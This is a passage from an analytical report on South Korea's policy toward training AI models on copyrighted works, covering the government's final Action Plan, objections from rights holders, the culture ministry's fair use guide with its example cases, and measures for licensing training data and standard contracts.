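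The statement's accusation that the government was going against a global trend was weaker, because countries differed on whether to allow AI training without permission. The European Union lets even commercial companies mine works for data unless the owners have opted out, and Japan allows training without permission unless it unreasonably harms the owner's interests. But Australia ruled out such an exception in October 2025, and in March 2026, after the Korean statement, the British government said it no longer preferred an exception with an opt-out.

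### The final plan

The committee made a partial concession at the roundtable on 15 January. Its officials said that "use first, pay later" would not apply to works with clear owners and an established market, such as news, books and music, but they presented this as a clarification. The committee and the science ministry wrote the distinction into the final version, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), which they published in February. The table compares the two versions.

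| | Draft, December 2025 | Final plan, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Works with a known owner and an established market | Use first, pay later under consideration unless the owner opted out | Ordinary licensing, with government support for trade |
| Works with no market or no identifiable owner | Use first, pay later unless the owner opted out | Same |
| Amendment to the Copyright Act | By the end of June 2026 | Proposal by the end of June, bill by the end of September |
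| Amendment to the AI Basic Act, or a separate AI act | By the end of June 2026 | Bill by the end of December |

The committee attached conditions for works without a market. The company must have lawful access to the work. The law should require developers to keep their training data and publish an outline of it, and the ministries should give owners an easy way to refuse. In its notes, the committee suggested that developers might check whether a model can reproduce the originals. Payment remained the least developed part. The committee mentioned revenue sharing, funds and vouchers as long-term possibilities, without choosing one.

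This was a real concession to newspapers, publishers and music societies, but it did less for people who work alone. The committee described an established market as one where the owner is clearly known and bodies such as copyright management societies exist. An illustrator who posts her work online and sells permissions by email has some market for her work, but no society represents her. The plan contains no test for deciding whether that market counts as established. If it doesn't, she has to opt out or let companies train on her pictures first.

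The committee still ultimately wanted an exception for collecting and analysing web data to train models. It also proposed separate treatment for AI development with large public benefits, such as the sovereign foundation model project. The science ministry was to draft a law letting developers on such projects train on copyrighted works in keeping with the purpose of fair use. It is not obvious why developers should get easier access to other people's work because the government selected them, especially as most of the selected teams are commercial companies. The committee required both ministries to secure sufficient agreement between AI companies and creators before submitting either bill.

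Rights holders were not satisfied, and 19 Korean and international organisations wrote to the committee and to Kim Dong-ah, a member of the National Assembly, on 14 May, asking the government not to introduce any exception. Their letter, *Text and Data Mining (TDM) exception for copyrighted works* (Motion Picture Association, Directors Guild of Korea and others, 2026), argued that companies would have no reason to negotiate for a licence if the law let them train without one. The organisations also doubted that a broad commercial exception would pass the three-step test in international copyright treaties. The test contains the two conditions of Korea's fair use clause and also limits exceptions to certain special cases.

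To show that licensing works, the letter put the global market for AI training datasets at nearly 2.62 billion dollars in 2024. That figure probably overstates the case, because a training dataset can consist of street photographs that the seller took and labelled itself, and the sale of such a dataset is little evidence that novelists can sell training rights. The argument about incentives is still a good one, since it does not depend on the figure. A rule that allows free training wherever no market exists makes a market less likely to develop there.

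### Why public works were easier

In the same item 32, the committee asked the culture ministry for practical ways to open rights-cleared public works to AI training by the end of March. None of the reports on the protests mentions an objection to this. The ministry had already introduced its two labels by the time the final plan came out.

Public and private works differ mainly in who gives permission and how much income they could lose. When a ministry puts the AI type on its press releases, the owner is agreeing to the training. Its staff have already been paid, and nobody was buying the press releases. A novelist, by contrast, lives on the sales of her books, and under "use first, pay later" the government would have given permission on her behalf. Public works raise the same conflict only where an agency labels something that a contractor or photographer partly owns.

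But public works are not a substitute for the material in dispute. According to the committee, the large foreign companies have used most of what is available online and are now investing heavily in books, examinations and broadcasts that are not. A model can learn a lot about housing subsidies from government reports, but very little about how Koreans talk to their friends. The labels therefore only postponed the argument over private works.

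### The fair use guide

On 26 February the culture ministry and the Korea Copyright Commission published a guide to fair use in generative AI training. It explains how the four factors in Article 35-5 might apply to training and illustrates them with invented cases, but it does not change the law. Shin & Kim's summary lists the main considerations under each factor.

**Purpose and character of the use.** A use is more likely to be fair if it gives the work a new purpose than if it serves the original one. Commercial use counts against the developer but does not rule out fair use. Collecting works with a web crawler does not rule it out either. How the developer got the work also matters, including whether it used a pirated copy or bypassed copy protection.

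**Type of work.** Using factual works is easier to justify than using novels, films, art and music, which people enjoy for their own sake. It is also easier to justify using published works than unpublished ones.

On the amount used, the ministry counts copying a whole work against the developer, but a complete copy may still be acceptable if the purpose makes it necessary. Without that exception, the rule would be a serious obstacle, since training normally requires the whole text.

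The **effect on the market** depends on whether the use replaces demand for the original or for works based on it, in today's market or one reasonably likely to develop. Lost sales count as harm, and lost opportunities to sell a licence can too.

The likely lawful examples include a developer who trains a model on open-access papers to summarise scientific and technical research. The developer copies the papers in full but extracts their ideas and data without imitating their expression, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI News-Summary Services That Swallow Entire Articles Deemed 'Illegal'*. The likely unlawful examples include a company that crawls whole newspaper articles without permission and offers automatic summaries of them. Readers of the summaries have less reason to visit the newspaper, which loses subscriptions and advertising.

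Both products summarise texts that their developers copy in full. The important difference is their effect on the originals. A news summary competes directly with the article, while a summary of an open-access paper, which is free anyway, may even bring the paper more readers.

Two other examples show that neither payment nor profit determines whether a use infringes. An education company that buys hundreds of digital textbooks, trains a model on them and generates new textbooks probably infringes, even though it paid for every copy, because its books would compete with the originals. A commercial company can probably use films it has lawfully bought to analyse how criminals move and develop crime-prevention technology, because the technology would not be a substitute for watching the films.

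The hardest case is an ordinary chatbot, which falls between these examples. A company may train one model on news, textbooks and scientific papers, and customers may use it to write a poem, check a contract or learn what happened in parliament that morning. Only the last use competes with a newspaper. A court would have to decide whether to judge the training by everything the model can do or only by the uses that harm the owner who is suing, and the ministry's examples support both approaches.

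The position on crawling also has a limit. The Asia Business Daily reports that the guide treats it as infringement to collect training data by getting around protective measures on paid platforms, and that it counts the robots.txt standard among those measures. If courts agree, operators of such platforms already have a kind of opt-out without an amendment to the Copyright Act. The protection is slightly odd, since robots.txt is a request that crawlers can technically ignore.

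The newspaper's headline calls the news-summary service "illegal", which overstates the guide's legal force. Shin & Kim point out that the guide's examples are not the culture ministry's official interpretation of the law, and that courts decide each case on its facts. Culture minister Choi Hwi-young promised to revise the guide as new rulings and technology appear. In the final Action Plan, written while the guide was still in preparation, the strategy committee said the guide was unlikely to remove the legal risk completely.

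Korean courts had not ruled on the question when Lee studied it in 2025. In their May 2026 letter, the rights holders asked the government to wait for the results of at least two significant cases alleging infringement by AI developers, but they did not name the cases or the courts. In April 2025, the Korea Newspaper Association complained to the Fair Trade Commission that Naver was abusing its market dominance by unfairly training on news. According to figures from a parliamentary audit that October, news made up 13.1 percent of the data Naver used for AI development.

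Foreign courts have disagreed about whether AI training infringes copyright. A German court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had violated copyright by training on song lyrics, while some American courts have accepted training on books as fair use. The American rulings do not bind Korean courts, but they are probably more relevant to a Korean judge, because Korea adopted its fair use clause to implement its free trade agreement with the United States, according to Stephens.

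### Help with buying data

Alongside the guide, the government announced measures to make it easier for developers to pay for works instead of relying on fair use. The culture ministry is to build a system for sharing rights information, so that developers can look up who owns a work. The science ministry is to connect that information with private data exchanges, where companies buy and sell datasets. The Copyright Commission planned a desk to advise developers and owners and to mediate their disputes.

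The science ministry also promised to apply the tax credit for research and development to the cost of buying training data, The Asia Business Daily reported. A company that buys a newspaper archive could then subtract part of the price from its tax bill. This would be most useful to a profitable company such as Naver, because a start-up that makes no profit owes little tax in the year it buys the data. The Action Plan includes a voucher that small AI companies could spend on training data, which would suit start-ups better. The science ministry was to work out the details of the voucher by the end of September.

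In June the government also planned to support the launch of insurance for companies whose AI infringes copyright, and to help companies buy it, according to Park Jin-hyuk (2026) in *'AI가 저작권 침해하면 어쩌지'…AI 정책보험 나온다*. Choi Hongseop of Maum AI had asked for something similar at the meeting on data regulation in July 2025. Insurance makes the cost of a lawsuit more predictable for a small company, but it does not give the company permission to use any work. An insurer would presumably want to know where the training data came from before setting a price.

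### Contracts for AI training

The committee said Korea's market in training data was small because many owners could not sell even if they wanted to. It found that unclear rights often led owners to refuse a sale or made one impossible. A television drama, for example, involves a scriptwriter, actors, composers and a production company. Their contracts cover broadcasts, repeats and perhaps streaming, but older ones are unlikely to mention AI training, so a broadcaster that sells its archive to a developer might be selling rights that the scriptwriter still holds.

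It proposed that the culture ministry issue standard contracts for licensing and transferring copyright for AI training and evaluation by the end of September 2026. By the end of the year, the ministry was also to add a clause on AI training to all the standard contracts that people already use when they publish a book, set an examination or make a programme. The added clause may matter more in the long run, because it would settle who can sell the training rights before anyone tries to buy them, though it can't fix older contracts, such as those signed in 2010.

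Stephens called the standard contracts "heavy-handed market intervention" that would stifle voluntary licensing. That seems exaggerated, because a template does not oblige anyone to license a work, and it could save a small publisher the cost of having a lawyer draft a contract. A template could still hurt creators if its terms favoured developers and large buyers refused to accept other terms.

Some owners began to make their own arrangements. On 20 January, a week after signing the protest statement, the Korea Broadcasting Association met the committee and discussed a reasonable structure for distributing and trading copyrighted works, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National AI Strategy Committee and Broadcasting Association Forge Cooperation*. In November the publishers' association reached an agreement with Flitto, a Korean company that sells language data. An association can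 negotiate for its members but does not normally own their books, so a developer who wants to train on a particular novel needs permission from the publisher, and also from the author if she has kept the relevant rights.

The culture ministry, the Copyright Commission and Shin & Kim scheduled a public hearing on two draft standard contracts for 26 November, nearly two months after the finished contracts were due. ZDNet Korea reported three days before the hearing that the ministry intended to issue the final versions before the end of the year.

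A contract can settle questions that the labels on public works leave open, such as whether "training" covers testing and retrieval. It can also state whether the developer may keep its copies for the next version of the model, and who pays if the chatbot reproduces a page. The price is likely to be harder to agree on. Nobody can measure how much one novel improves a large model, so publishers and developers will probably set prices by counting words or copying the terms of earlier deals.

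If the contracts succeed, they may also weaken the fair use defence for companies that do not sign them. Under the February guide, a lost opportunity to sell a licence can count as harm to the market. A developer that trained on a publisher's books in 2025 could argue that there was hardly any market for training licences, so there was little to harm. That argument will be much harder to make once publishers routinely sell such licences on standard terms.
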